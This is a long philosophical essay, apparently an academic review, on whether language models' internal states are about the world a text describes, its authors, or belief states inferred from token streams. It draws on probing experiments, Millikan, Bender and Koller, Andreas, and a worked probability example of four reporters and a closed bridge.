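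Shai and colleagues trained small networks on two other sources of this kind and tried to read the belief states from the networks' internal states. For a source with three hidden states, the belief states should form a fractal, and this pattern appeared gradually in the network during training. It disappeared when they shuffled which belief state went with which input. In the other network, distances between internal states matched distances between belief states (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit) much better than they matched distances between next-token predictions (R² = 0.31). Both sources were tiny, with at most five hidden states and three tokens, and Shai and colleagues did not test whether the networks used the belief states.

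The later paper *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) notes that the same patterns occur in recurrent networks, an older design that processes a sequence one step at a time. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested six ordinary open language models without training them further. They gave each model sequences of 20,000 letters from 40 hidden sources, most of them newly designed. The model had to infer from its context both the kind of source and the state it was in. Probes recovered the belief states with R² between 0.83 and 0.99. When Balcells and colleagues replaced one belief state with another inside a model, its predictions generally moved towards those that fitted the new state.

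Balcells and colleagues selected sources that the models could predict well, and they acknowledge that this kind of probe can find structure that the model doesn't encode. They also leave open whether the extra information affects predictions beyond the next token. Still, the results make it hard to argue that a model's states can only mirror the latest tokens.

A stream of tokens doesn't identify its hidden source, because, as Shai and colleagues point out, infinitely many hidden mechanisms can generate the same stream. One can even describe a belief state without mentioning a source, as what is common to all the contexts that make the same continuations likely. In *Beliefs in Feedback*, Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026) trained networks on the output of two simulated agents responding to each other and found a separate set of internal states for each agent, much as a model might keep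 track of two people in a conversation. The statistics alone can't show that there were two agents, though, because they also prove that any pair of interleaved streams can be described as two agents in feedback, whatever produced it.

Real text has the same ambiguity. In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) discuss a network trained to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. One of its neurons tracked whether a review was positive or negative, and Li and colleagues treat this as a model of the writer's state of mind. But good products tend to get positive reviews, so the neuron presumably also carried information about the products.

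## The world described as the distal cause

People read product reviews, traffic reports, recipes and most other non-fiction mostly to learn about the subject, not the writer's mood. The world described, meaning the objects, events and facts that a text is about, is therefore a natural candidate for the distal cause.

Suppose a town closes a bridge. A cyclist finds a barrier across the road and tells a reporter, who writes "The bridge is closed". Software turns the sentence into tokens, and the tokens reach a model:

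closed bridge → cyclist's belief → reporter's belief → text → tokens → internal state of the model

The bridge closure leads to the tokens through two people, the cyclist and the reporter, so this chain can fail in ways that the chain of light and nerves from the worm to the toad's midbrain can't. The cyclist may have gone to the wrong bridge, or the reporter may be lying. When nothing goes wrong, the closure causes the tokens in an ordinary sense, because the reporter would have written something else if the bridge had been open.

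### Rain on the roof and rain in words

In *Direct Perception Through Language*, Ruth Millikan argues that understanding language is another form of sensory perception of the world, and that it makes no difference in principle if the causal chain passes through other people. One of her examples is rain, which sounds different on a roof, on earth, on snow and on water, though a listener can hear it as rain in each case. It sounds different again when someone says "It's raining", or says so in French or German. Millikan holds that the listener normally perceives the rain in these cases too, without first forming beliefs about the words or the speaker's intentions.

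If she is right, understanding speech looks a lot like perceptual constancy, in that the rain stays the same while the stimuli, including sentences about it, vary.

Millikan argues that if one thing is a sign of a second, and the second is a sign of a third, then the first is also a sign of the third. In her house, a certain sound means that the dehumidifier has come on, which means that a power cut is over. A child could hear the sound simply as the power coming back, without knowing about the dehumidifier. Similarly, a rabbit recognises a fox from patterns on its retina but doesn't need to represent the patterns. By the same reasoning, a reader of "The bridge is closed" might perceive the closure without representing the reporter.

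Such chains hold only in certain settings. In Millikan's summer cabin, an indistinguishable sound comes from the refrigerator and means there is still some propane. A listener has to be sensitive to the difference between the house and the cabin. A text-only model has a similar task when it receives "The bridge is closed", which might come from a traffic report or a novel. It can use only the other tokens to tell which.

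Unlike Millikan's listeners, a model also has no acquaintance with rain outside language. *Why language is not a “direct medium”* (1998), a commentary on her account of how language helps people acquire concepts, argues that descriptions can't be separated from perception in the way her view requires. If so, a system that has only descriptions is worse off than a person who hears about the rain from a friend.

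### What a listener doesn't get from testimony

Pierre Jacob disputes Millikan's view in *Why Verbal Understanding is Unlikely to be an Extended Form of Perception*, partly because testimony doesn't relate the thing described to the listener's own position. Someone who sees a cup on a table in good light also sees its shape, colour and location, and can reach for it. But if they only hear "There is a cup on the table" from the next room, they may believe it without any definite expectation about the cup's colour or direction. Millikan accepts that testimony and perception differ in this way.

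The objection shows that reading is unlike vision. It less clearly shows that reading is not perception, because we may also learn little from a smell about where its source is. But this comparison won't persuade anyone who agrees with Burge that smell is largely registration rather than perception.

Jacob also points out that many sentences describe nothing that anyone could perceive. "Close the bridge" requests a closure rather than reporting one. "There is no greatest integer" describes a fact that people can't see or hear. The world described can therefore be the distal cause only where the text is about things that have effects, and it is doubtful that numbers have any.

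Jacob's remaining objection concerns what a speaker has in mind. A person in Paris who says "It's raining" on the phone may mean that it is raining in Chicago. "Everyone is asleep" usually means everyone in a particular household. To know which place or which people the speaker means, the listener apparently has to represent some of the speaker's beliefs. Millikan says this is unnecessary.

*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (Hattiangadi and Schoubye, 2025) describes a case that makes this problem worse. A woman called Sita sees a piece of sports equipment stuck in a window, mistakes it for the flying mammal, and says "A bat is stuck in the window". Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to call her statement false, even though the sentence is true on one reading. They conclude that her intention helps to determine what she said.

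The sports bat caused the sentence, but the sentence is about an animal that was never there. Tracing a text's causes back into the world therefore doesn't always lead to what the text describes, even when the text is sincere. Such cases are rare, and a traffic report normally names the bridge, so a reader can often interpret a text without considering the writer's beliefs.

### How much of the perceptible world text preserves

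Even if understanding speech is not perception, text might still do for a model some of what light does for an eye. Critics of text-only systems argue that such systems can't represent the world meaningfully because they can't perceive it. These critics often appeal to the symbol grounding problem, the question of how symbols inside a computer could mean anything apart from people's interpretations of them.

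Yetman (2025) replies in *Text as a source of perceptual signal* that perception begins with receptivity to some source of signal, such as light waves, pressure waves or airborne chemicals. His premises are that text written by people carries enough information about the world to be such a source, and that recent language models are receptive to it in the appropriate way. He concludes that symbol grounding doesn't require images or sound. He does not conclude that models perceive, because receptivity belongs only to the earliest stages of perceptual processing. In Burge's terms, it may be no more than registration.

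Several studies bear on the first premise. In *Language captures rich information about perceptibility*, LNU, Pernell and colleagues asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4, sighted adults and adults blind from birth whether someone could see or hear a thing in various scenarios. The scenarios varied in distance, from right next to the observer to across the street or a block away, and in duration, such as a glance or a stare. The blind and sighted groups agreed closely, and both models' answers correlated highly with theirs. GPT-4's answers depended on size, distance and duration much as people's did, although both models underestimated what people can perceive. So text contains some information about how visibility depends on size and distance.

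Bodily experience is harder to recover. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, asked four models to rate about 4,442 words on questions such as how much people experience a flower by smelling it, or through actions of the torso. They checked whether each model agreed with individual people less than people agreed with each other. They found no evidence of lower agreement in 16 of 28 comparisons on non-sensorimotor dimensions, such as how exciting a word is, but this was true of only 4 of 24 comparisons on the senses and 2 of 20 on movement.

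It isn't clear how much images help. Xu and colleagues found that models trained on images as well as text were closer to people on visual dimensions. But in *Does Visual Grounding Enhance the Understanding of Embodied Knowledge* (2025), models with vision did no better than their text-only counterparts on sensory contrasts. The best overall score, 72 per cent, came from BERT, an old text-only model.

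More recent models still differ from people in what they mention unprompted. Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026), in *The Grounding Gap*, asked 21 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, what comes to mind for abstract nouns such as "justice", and sorted the answers into categories such as sensory experience, emotion and word association. No model's pattern across words correlated with the human pattern above 0.37. They estimated that two groups of people would correlate at about 0.97. When they asked models to rate nouns on named dimensions such as colour and emotion, the best model reached 0.76, against a human ceiling of about 0.89. The models evidently have much of the information but, when answering freely, don't use it as people do.

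All these studies use human answers as the standard. A model could score well by learning what people say about sounds and smells, which is not quite the same as learning about the sounds and smells themselves. Wang, Isola and Cheung (2025), in *Words That Make Language Models Perceive*, avoid this problem by comparing text-only Qwen3 models with a vision model trained only on images. They gave a language model the captions of 1,024 pictures and recorded which captions it treated as similar, then checked whether the vision model treated the corresponding pictures as similar.

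The overlap increased when the researchers told the language model to imagine seeing the scene and let it write a continuation. For the caption "Nasi goreng Pattaya", the name of a rice dish, the model normally wrote about where the dish comes from, and the nearest captions included one about a Sri Lankan lizard. When told to imagine seeing it, the model described fried rice and omelette, and the nearest captions were about other food. Adding random visual words to captions reduced the overlap, so visual vocabulary alone doesn't explain the increase. These results are better evidence for Yetman's first premise than agreement with human ratings is, though they concern things that people have photographed and described at length.

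### The octopus and the missing coconut

Text may carry much information about the world without a model's internal states being about that world. In *Climbing towards NLU*, Bender and Koller (2020) argue that a system trained only on the form of language can't learn meaning, which they define as a relation between an expression and what people use it to communicate.

In a thought experiment by Bender and Koller, two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and exchange telegraph messages through an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It can't observe the islands, but it becomes good at predicting B's replies. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place. It manages small talk well. When A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult, the octopus can only reply "Cool idea, great job!", because B used to say that about similar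 messages. Then a bear chases A, who asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, and the octopus has no idea what she means.

This hasn't held up well as a prediction about what text-trained systems could say. Bender and Koller put the bear question to GPT-2, which answered "You're not going to get away with this!" Today's chatbots can answer such a question with sensible advice. They learned from text that includes a lot about bears and sticks, while the octopus had only two islanders' conversations to learn from.

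Better answers don't refute Bender and Koller's other claim, that the octopus couldn't pick out a coconut from among other objects. But on a causal theory, it matters that coconuts caused A to write about them. The question is whether that link is enough for the octopus's words to refer to coconuts.

A text-only model's inputs, outputs and training are all text, apart from signals based on human feedback, so it is hard to see how it could represent anything else. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, calls this the text-boundedness challenge. One could answer that the model's states correlate with the word "coconut", which in turn correlates with coconuts. Williams replies that people often use words when the things they stand for are absent, as when they talk about the past, the future, or things that are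 false, abstract or fictional.

This is a strong objection to treating single words as signs of nearby objects, but it has less force against whole statements. The word "bridge" is poor evidence of a bridge near the writer, while "The bridge is closed" on a council's website is good evidence about a particular bridge, wherever the writer is. A history book can also be reliable about people who died centuries ago. Fiction remains a problem, and so do announcements about next week, since a closure that hasn't happened yet can't have caused its announcement, which was caused by somebody's plan.

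### Training as a reason to track facts

Williams thinks the challenge can be met. He considers theories in which internal states represent things because the relations among the states mirror those among the things. In a rat's brain, for example, cells that respond to neighbouring places tend to be active together, and the rat may use this pattern to plan a route. Such resemblances are easy to find and often mean nothing, so Williams requires that the system use the resemblance and that its success depend on how close the resemblance is.

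The right measure of success for a language model is disputed. Suppose Poland moved its capital from Warsaw to Kraków and hardly anyone knew. A model that still answered "Warsaw" would be wrong about Poland, though it would correctly predict what people were likely to write. Williams argues that a model's training determines which standard applies. Pretraining rewards likely text whether it is true or false. In posttraining, people rate answers for honesty and helpfulness, so an answer can be rated lower because it is false. A posttrained model's task can therefore include getting facts right.

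Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, also rely on posttraining. In their later summary, a state must meet two conditions to be grounded. It must carry information about something in the world, perhaps through a long chain, and training or evolution must have selected it because it carries that information. A model can meet the first condition indirectly, because people who live in the world write its training text. Humans also learn about quarks and ancient cities indirectly, but Coelho Mollo and Millière acknowledge that a language model differs substantially because it depends entirely on such chains. Training for factual accuracy can meet the second condition. They don't claim that a model which meets both has a mind or understands language.

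Posttraining links a model to the facts less directly than this suggests. Raters can mark an answer down only if they believe it is false, and a rater who hadn't heard about Kraków would approve of "Warsaw". A reader named Wojciech Kryszak raised a broader objection in a comment on Coelho Mollo and Millière's summary, asking what is special about a language model when engineers also tune an ordinary industrial controller so that its internal states guide successful behaviour. Coelho Mollo and Millière could accept that such a controller represents things too, but this would move them towards the broad use of "representation" that Burge rejects.

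Experiments could help show whether a model relies on facts or on patterns of words. For example, "Australia" probably occurs more often with "Sydney" than with "Canberra", the actual capital. Williams suggests adjusting a model's internal states to match either the real capitals or the word statistics, and seeing which adjustment improves its performance more. Chen and colleagues (2023) ran a similar experiment. They used a probe to read a city's latitude and longitude from two models' internal states, then pushed the states away from the correct values. The models became much worse at naming the country the city is in. But the experiment did not test an adjustment to word statistics, so it doesn't decide between the two explanations.

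### One bridge and four reporters

The reporters' beliefs are also a candidate for the distal cause, and they are closer to the text than the closed bridge is. A calculation shows when reports are better evidence for one than for the other.

Suppose that the probability of the bridge being closed is 0.2 before any news arrives. Each reporter has the right belief about it 95 per cent of the time, and writes what they believe 98 per cent of the time. Let C mean that the bridge is closed, B that a given reporter believes it is closed, and W that this reporter writes "closed". Then

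P(B) = 0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.23

P(W) = 0.23 × 0.98 + 0.77 × 0.02 = 0.2408

P(B | W) = (0.23 × 0.98) / 0.2408 = 0.94

If the bridge is closed, the reporter may write "closed" after forming the right belief and reporting it, or after forming the wrong belief and misreporting it. The same two routes exist, with the numbers exchanged, if the bridge is open:

P(W | C) = 0.95 × 0.98 + 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.932

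P(W | not C) = 0.05 × 0.98 + 0.95 × 0.02 = 0.068

P(C | W) = (0.2 × 0.932) / 0.2408 = 0.77

So one report is better evidence of what the reporter believes than of the closure.

More reports raise the probability of a closure. If the reporters work independently, each report multiplies the odds of a closure by 0.932 / 0.068, or about 13.7. The odds start at 0.2 to 0.8, or 0.25, and after four reports they are 0.25 × 13.7⁴, or roughly 8,800 to 1, which is a probability of 0.9999.

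The other reports also tell us something about what the first reporter believes, but only by making the closure more likely. If the bridge is closed, a reporter who wrote "closed" believed it with probability 0.931 / 0.932, or 0.9989. If the bridge is open, the figure is 0.049 / 0.068, or 0.72. Weighting these by the probability of each case after four reports gives

0.9999 × 0.9989 + 0.0001 × 0.72 ≈ 0.999

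| Independent reports of "closed" | Probability that the bridge is closed | Probability that a given reporter believes it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.77 | 0.94 |
| 2 | 0.979 | 0.993 |
| 3 | 0.9984 | 0.9985 |
| 4 | 0.9999 | 0.9989 |

From the fourth report on, the bridge's closure is more certain than this reporter's belief in it. However many colleagues agree, there is still about one chance in 900 that this reporter believed the bridge was open and wrote "closed" by mistake or as a lie. The chance that the bridge is open keeps shrinking with each report that agrees, because the state of the bridge is a cause of all the reports.

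Some nearer causes are more certain than the bridge closure, though. The texts are certain because they are in the model's context. The probability that at least three of the four reporters believe the bridge is closed is 0.99996, slightly higher than the probability of the closure.

If the other three reporters copied the first, the four reports give no more evidence than one, and the probability that the bridge is closed falls back to 0.77. Even a suspicion of copying makes a large difference. If there is a 10 per cent chance that the three copied and a 90 per cent chance that all four worked independently, the probability is 0.97. Newspapers often print the same agency story, so a system that only counted reports would set the probability far too high. To judge whether the bridge is closed, a model may have to track who wrote each report and where they got their information.

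### Neander's rule applied to text

Correlation favours the text over its causes. When responding to a nearer cause is a means of responding to a more distant one, however, Neander's rule favours the distant one. A reader of traffic news responds to the words and the reporters' beliefs in order to respond to the state of the bridge, not the other way round. The rule therefore favours the bridge's closure over the text, any one reporter's belief, and what most of the reporters believe.

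This assumes that training favoured responding to things like closures, which is Neander's first condition. Posttraining for accuracy gives some reason to think it did. For a base model it is an open question, because pretraining favours whatever improves prediction, and tracking patterns of words may be enough for that. If tracking bridges did improve prediction, the model's state could still be about the bridge even though prediction was the ultimate goal, just as a toad's state can be about worms even though the toad responds to them in order to eat.

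The rule was also meant for perception, so applying it to text means either accepting something like Millikan's view or extending the rule beyond its original purpose. It can also still lead to a cause that is too distant, as it did with the potassium insects. If cracked girders cause nearly all the closures in a region, responding to closures may be a means of responding to cracks. Text does provide a reason to stop at the closure, which the toad's case lacked, because by the conventions of English the sentence means that the bridge is closed and doesn't mention a crack. But those conventions determine the meaning of the sentence, and showing that the model's internal state has the same content takes a further argument.

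When a novelist writes that a bridge is closed, the bridge may not exist. If it doesn't, it can't be the distal cause of the text, and the causal chain starts with the novelist.

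## The authors of the text as the distal cause

If we want a distal cause that almost every text has, the person who wrote the text is a better candidate than the thing it describes, because even lies, honest mistakes and novels have authors.

Writers also leave more of a mark on a text than bridges do. A bridge closure doesn't determine whether the report says "closed" or "shut", mentions the mayor, or runs to two lines or two pages. The reporter's aims and habits settle all that, and a model trained on next-token prediction has to predict it. The closure itself affects the text only through the reporter. Someone who wrongly believes that the bridge is open will write "open", whatever the bridge is like. In terms of probability,

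P(text | reporter's state of mind, bridge) = P(text | reporter's state of mind)

A predictor with complete information about the reporter's mind could therefore ignore the bridge. No predictor has that much information, and the state of the bridge remains a good clue to what the reporter believes.

### Schulte's preference for the nearer cause

Neander's rule favoured the bridge over the reporter. Schulte's immediacy condition, which selects the nearest of several equally natural causes, instead favours the reporter's belief that the bridge is closed. The belief is nearer to the text than the bridge is, and "the reporter believes that the bridge is closed" is no more disjunctive than "the bridge is closed".

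But the reporter's intention to tell readers that the bridge is closed is even nearer to the text than the belief, and it seems just as natural, so the condition picks out the intention instead. A liar can have that intention without the belief. On Schulte's theory, then, the model's state would mean something like "someone means to say that the bridge is closed", and a lie could never make it inaccurate.

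Schulte counts only causes that were at work during selection, so whether this is a plausible result or a defect depends on what training rewarded. Pretraining rewards predicting lies as well as true reports. The writer's intention was present in both cases and the fact only in the true reports, so the result is plausible for a base model. It looks like a defect for a model that posttraining has adjusted for accuracy, because a user who asks whether the bridge is closed and gets a false "yes" has received a wrong answer, even if somebody did mean to say that it was closed.

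The immediacy condition matters less when there are several reporters. Their intentions form a disjunction ("this reporter's intention, or that one's, or a third one's"), while the bridge's closure is one simple cause of all the reports. Schulte's naturalness condition therefore favours the closure before the immediacy condition applies. On his theory, the author is the distal cause of a text with a single source, and the world is the distal cause of texts about a widely reported event.

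Garson's objection to the potassium case, that both properties belong to one insect, does not apply here because a reporter and a bridge are different objects. The question is which of them the state is about. On the Dretskean argument that Garson prefers, the answer depends on what the growing list of signs has in common. Many reports of one event have that event in common, while one reporter's collected articles have the reporter in common.

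### Andreas's proposal

Andreas (2022) argues in *Language Models as Agent Models* that a model predicting the next token can sometimes infer rough, partial representations of the beliefs, desires and intentions of whoever produced the text, and of other people mentioned in it. Andreas also claims that these representations affect what the model writes next, much as a person's intentions affect their writing.

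The argument starts from a simple picture of how text arises. An agent has beliefs B and desires D, forms an intention I to communicate something, and produces an utterance U:

(B, D) ~ p(agent)

I ~ p(intention | B, D)

U ~ p(utterance | I)

The sign ~ means "is drawn from". A model receives only the utterances, but it could predict them better by working backwards to the earlier steps. Andreas gives the example of a text that begins by announcing the best evidence that rutabagas are sentient. Working out what else a person with this opinion would believe helps to predict the rest of the text, while facts about root vegetables are of little use.

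To show that a network can learn to do this, Andreas invented an encyclopedia with three types of author. A-type authors believe one set of statements, B-type authors believe another, and O-type authors believe everything in both sets, even where the statements conflict. Andreas generated 10,000 articles of ten statements each and trained a small recurrent network on them without labels for author type. The network then produced articles of its own, of which 31 per cent fitted an A-type author, 33 per cent a B-type author, and the rest only an O-type author. A probe on the network's internal state partway through an article identified the author type with 98 per cent accuracy. When Andreas set the network's starting state to the average for A-type articles, it produced A-type statements 89 per cent of the time.

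The encyclopedia as a whole contradicts itself, so the network could not have predicted it well with a single consistent picture of the world. It learned which statements occur together. The network would behave the same way if three machines had produced the articles, but it is natural to call what it learned knowledge of an author because we know that authors wrote them.

Andreas's evidence from real text includes the neuron mentioned earlier that tracked the tone of product reviews. Radford and colleagues (2017) trained its network on 82 million Amazon reviews. The neuron separated positive from negative reviews with 92 per cent accuracy, and fixing it at a high or low value changed the tone of the reviews the network wrote.

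For beliefs, Andreas relies on a 2021 experiment by Belinda Li, Maxwell Nye and Andreas, in which models read text adventures and descriptions of simple laboratory procedures. Probes recovered facts about the objects in these texts, including facts the text only implied, with up to 97 per cent accuracy. When the experimenters edited a model's internal state so that a full beaker became an empty one, the model never produced an instruction to pour from it. Andreas counts this as a representation of what the agent in the text believes. It could equally be a representation of the beaker, because the agent in such a text is normally right about the beaker, and the two can be told apart only when the agent is wrong.

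One of Andreas's samples from GPT-3 does contain such an agent. In the prompt, someone called Pat watches a bowling ball and a leaf fall in a vacuum chamber. Given a prompt in which Pat is a physicist, the model wrote that Pat expects them to fall at the same rate. Given one in which Pat has never seen the demonstration, the model wrote that Pat expects the ball to land first, and added that this is incorrect. A single example proves little, but in this one the model's output distinguishes a person's belief from the fact.

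### The human picture of the world

Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, make a stronger claim: language models imitate the human picture of the world and not the world itself. Their paper also contains a theorem about what next-token prediction can recover. They assume that hidden "concepts" c generate both the context x and the next token. If the text nearly determines the concepts, and some further conditions hold, then a well-trained model's final internal state f(x) is approximately

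f(x) ≈ A[log p(c = cᵢ | x)]ᵢ + b

The bracket lists the log probability of each possible combination of concepts, given the text. A is a fixed matrix and b is a fixed vector. The internal state is close to a weighted sum of these log probabilities, which would explain why simple probes so often succeed.

Liu and colleagues make the claim about the human picture in an appendix, where they discuss what the theorem might mean. They argue that people work with a highly compressed version of their surroundings, and cite an estimate that human behaviour carries about 10 bits of information per second, while the senses take in about a billion. This version also contains things such as numbers, which they regard as tools of the human mind. Text records this version, so a model trained on text learns it.

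The theorem doesn't support that conclusion, because c could equally stand for the closed bridge or for somebody's belief that it is closed. The experiments don't support it either. In their tests on real language models, Liu and colleagues used 27 kinds of word pair, such as "accept" and "accepts" or "Austria" and "Vienna", and none of them contrasts a common belief with a fact.

A text-only model plausibly can learn little about things people have never noticed or recorded, but we can't infer from this limit what its states are about. A tourist who knows a city only from a map won't know about any street the mapmaker left out, yet the tourist's beliefs are still about the city.

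### Recognising one writer across subjects

If the author is the distal cause, constancy would mean recognising the same writer in very different texts. Suppose a doctor writes a discharge letter, a restaurant review and a message to her sister, all different in vocabulary, length and tone. A model with this constancy would represent the three texts as coming from one person, or at least represent some lasting attribute of hers, such as her age or first language, as the same in all of them.

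Subject and genre would then play the part that distance plays in size constancy, and a test has to vary them separately from the author:

| | Same subject | Different subject |
|---|---|---|
| Same author | Easy, because the words overlap | The model must find what the texts share apart from their subject |
| Different authors | The model must tell the authors apart despite the overlap | Easy, because the words differ |

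Without the harder combinations, a model could match the doctor's texts just by noticing that they all mention kidneys.

By this standard, the 98 per cent accuracy on Andreas's encyclopedia isn't evidence of constancy, since an author type there is only a choice of statements. The review neuron is better evidence of constancy across subjects, because Radford and colleagues trained the network on product reviews and evaluated it on film reviews. But the same person writes both favourable and unfavourable reviews, so the neuron tracked an attitude on one occasion rather than a particular writer.

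In the more recent *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) tested whether a model can work out who is supposed to be speaking. They gave Llama 3.3 70B up to 32 questions with first-person answers. Each answer contained a biographical fact about a historical figure but never the name. They then asked the model for its name, birthplace, era, occupation and the most important person in its life. The more facts they supplied, the more often the model answered as that figure.

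The model must have combined several clues to work out who the person was. But all the clues were about the person's life, so the model could identify the person from the subject matter. The doctor's sister might recognise her even from a paragraph about parking that contains no biographical facts. None of these experiments keeps the writer fixed while changing the subject matter, so none tests for constancy about an author.

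### When a character is wrong

The clearest way to distinguish the two candidates is to find texts in which somebody is mistaken. An early attempt to read truth from a model's internal states unintentionally led to such a test. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, wanted to find what a model knows without giving the probe any correct answers to learn from. Their method, contrast-consistent search, presents each question once with the answer "yes" and once with "no". It then looks for a probe that minimises, over all the questions, the sum of

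[p(yes) + p(no) − 1]² + min(p(yes), p(no))²

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second is small when the probe is confident. Burns and colleagues expected few features other than truth to be so consistent.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that any yes-or-no feature of the questions can meet the condition perfectly. For example, a probe for whether someone called Alice would answer "yes" gives p(yes) = 1 and p(no) = 0 whenever she would. Both terms are then zero, even if Alice is always wrong.

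Farquhar and colleagues then tried it on Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights. The model received film reviews, each followed by a sentence saying that Alice thought the review was positive or negative, chosen at random. Probes trained without labels accurately predicted Alice's opinion but not the review's sentiment. The prompt had introduced her as an expert whom everyone copies, which must have made her opinion conspicuous. When the researchers instead ended each prompt with "Banana" or "Shed" at random, many of the probes learned to detect those words, so such probes find whatever stands out most, whether or not it is an opinion.

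In a subtler version, the prompt described Alice as disliking capitalism and always giving a wrong answer when a text is about a company. Although she had not yet answered the final question, nearly half of the contrast-consistent probes predicted the wrong answer she would give about companies, while the other unsupervised methods mostly predicted the correct answer.

Farquhar and colleagues point out that their probe for Alice's stated opinion might only detect whether two occurrences of "positive" or "negative" match. Even so, probes trained with the correct labels worked well in all their experiments. The model's internal states therefore carried information about both the review and Alice, and which of the two a probe detected depended on how it was trained.

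Sturgeon and colleagues used labelled probes to test whether playing a character changes what a model represents as true. Their 15 characters included Darwin and other historical figures. For each character, they collected false statements that the character would have believed, such as the claim that a luminiferous aether transmits light. They compared these with statements on the same topics that are also false but that the character would have rejected. They set the probe's scale so that false statements average 0 and true ones average 1.

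Training Llama on 300 answers in a character's voice raised the falsehoods that the character would have believed by only 0.05. When the experimenters presented such a falsehood as the model's own statement and then asked whether it was sure, the model defended it 14.2 per cent of the time, compared with 64.9 per cent for statements that are true now and that the character would also have accepted. The direction in the model's internal states that separated what a character would believe from what it would reject was almost exactly at right angles to the direction for truth.

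More thorough character training had a larger effect, moving the falsehoods by about 0.12, and the model defended them 62 per cent of the time. The probe registered a bigger change, 0.28, for false statements that denied or excused historical atrocities after training on bad medical advice, which made the model misbehave more widely. Sturgeon and colleagues concede that their probe may respond to how coherent or likely a statement is. But if it does measure truth, ordinary role-play leaves the model's representation of the facts largely intact.

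*Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (Lampinen, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a very different result for conversations. The researchers trained a probe on Google's Gemma 3 to separate factual from non-factual answers to yes-or-no questions. They replayed conversations in which a chatbot discussed its own consciousness, or talked about chakras and eventually called itself a god. On questions about those topics, false answers came to score as more factual than true ones, while scores on general science questions stayed roughly the same. In a scripted argument between two models about whether they were conscious, the scores swung back and forth. The researchers had trained the probe to ignore a game in which the model gives the opposite of every right answer, so the probe was not simply tracking which answer the model had been told to give.

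It isn't clear why the two studies disagree. They used different models, topics and ways of establishing a character. Sturgeon and colleagues got similar results when they moved the test statements from the user's turn to the model's own, so that difference is unlikely to explain the disagreement. Together the studies suggest that a model can keep a character's opinions separate from settled facts, but that a direction that tracks facts in one context may follow the speaker in another.

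### Errors that most authors share

A character's mistake is relatively easy to detect because other texts contradict it. When nearly everyone makes the same mistake, agreement among texts is evidence that the belief is common, but it may be poor evidence that the belief is true. Unlike the four reporters of the bridge closure, people who all learned something from the same faulty textbook do not make their mistakes independently.

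Suppose a claim is as likely to be true as false, and the prevailing belief on such questions is right 90 per cent of the time. Each author independently writes in line with that belief 95 per cent of the time, and writes the opposite otherwise.

| Texts that all make the claim | Probability that it is the prevailing belief | Probability that it is true |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| 2 | 0.997 | 0.898 |
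| 3 | 0.9999 | 0.8999 |

Further texts make it more certain what people believe, but the probability that they are right never rises above 0.9. In the bridge case, a few independent reports made the fact more certain than what any one reporter believed. Here, the common belief remains more certain than the fact, however many texts agree.

TruthfulQA is a set of questions whose most frequent answer on the internet is wrong. Andreas reports its creators' finding that the larger models of the time were more likely to answer wrongly than the smaller ones. With an ordinary prompt, about 38 per cent of the answers were truthful. This rose to 58 per cent when the prompt attributed the answers to a careful Professor Smith, and fell below 20 per cent when the prompt contained conspiracy theories, although neither prompt gave any information about the questions.

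The model must therefore have had some correct answers that it did not normally give. Andreas suggests that it can tell true answers from false ones and is more likely to give the true ones when the supposed author wants to inform. But the model might only have learned what careful and careless people each say. Careful people are right more often, so the professor would improve the score on either explanation.

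A better test would use a fact that every author got wrong but that their texts contain evidence for. Ancient and medieval astronomers, for example, recorded the planets' positions quite well, though most believed that the planets circle the Earth. If a model trained only on their writings came to predict the positions by representing planets that circle the Sun, its states would match the facts better than the astronomers' beliefs did. The aether isn't a test of this kind for Llama, because Llama was also trained on texts by many modern authors who reject it.

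### Fiction, collective text and text without a human author

In one of Arthur Conan Doyle's stories, Dr Watson believes that Sherlock Holmes is dead. Keeping track of this belief would help a model predict Watson's next remark. But Watson never existed, so his belief can't have caused the text, and Doyle, who did cause it, didn't share the belief. Fictional characters therefore pose the same problem for the author account as fictional bridges do for the world account. A defender of the author account can say that the model's state is about what Doyle *intended* Watson to believe. That intention is a real cause of the text, but it is not Doyle's own picture of the world.

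Models seem to respond differently to text presented as fiction. Lampinen and colleagues found that a science-fiction story, clearly framed as a story, shifted models' representations of factuality much less than role-play conversations did.

Anonymous text is less of a problem, because an unknown writer is still a cause. Collective text is harder, because an encyclopedia article with a hundred editors may express a combination of beliefs that none of them holds. In Andreas's invented encyclopedia, every article had a single author. If an A-type and a B-type author had shared an article, it could have looked like the work of an O-type author, and the network would have inferred an author who didn't exist. The distal cause of a real collective text may be an editorial process, which probably doesn't have beliefs.

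Andreas acknowledges in a footnote that training text includes the output of automated processes with no intentions behind them. When a weather station publishes "21 °C", the temperature affects the text without anyone first having to believe that it is 21 degrees. Someone wrote the station's software, but that person's beliefs about today's temperature don't affect what the station publishes. The temperature is therefore a much better candidate for the distal cause than any author.

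Text from another language model is a different case, because the model usually has no instrument, such as a thermometer, to measure what it describes. What it writes about a bridge comes, through its training and context, from what people wrote, and it is disputed whether the model believes or intends anything. A model that reads such text may not treat it differently. Lampinen and colleagues found similar shifts whether Gemma had taken part in the conversation or received a script that another model had written. Attributing beliefs to the script's author could help a model predict the next line even if that author has none.

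## The conversation partner as the distal cause

Suppose a tenant pastes in a letter from her landlord refusing to return her deposit, and asks for help with a reply. The landlord is the author of the letter. The tenant is the conversation partner, because she put the letter into the model's context, and the reply should serve her interests, not his. In most chats one person fills both roles, so the difference is easy to miss.

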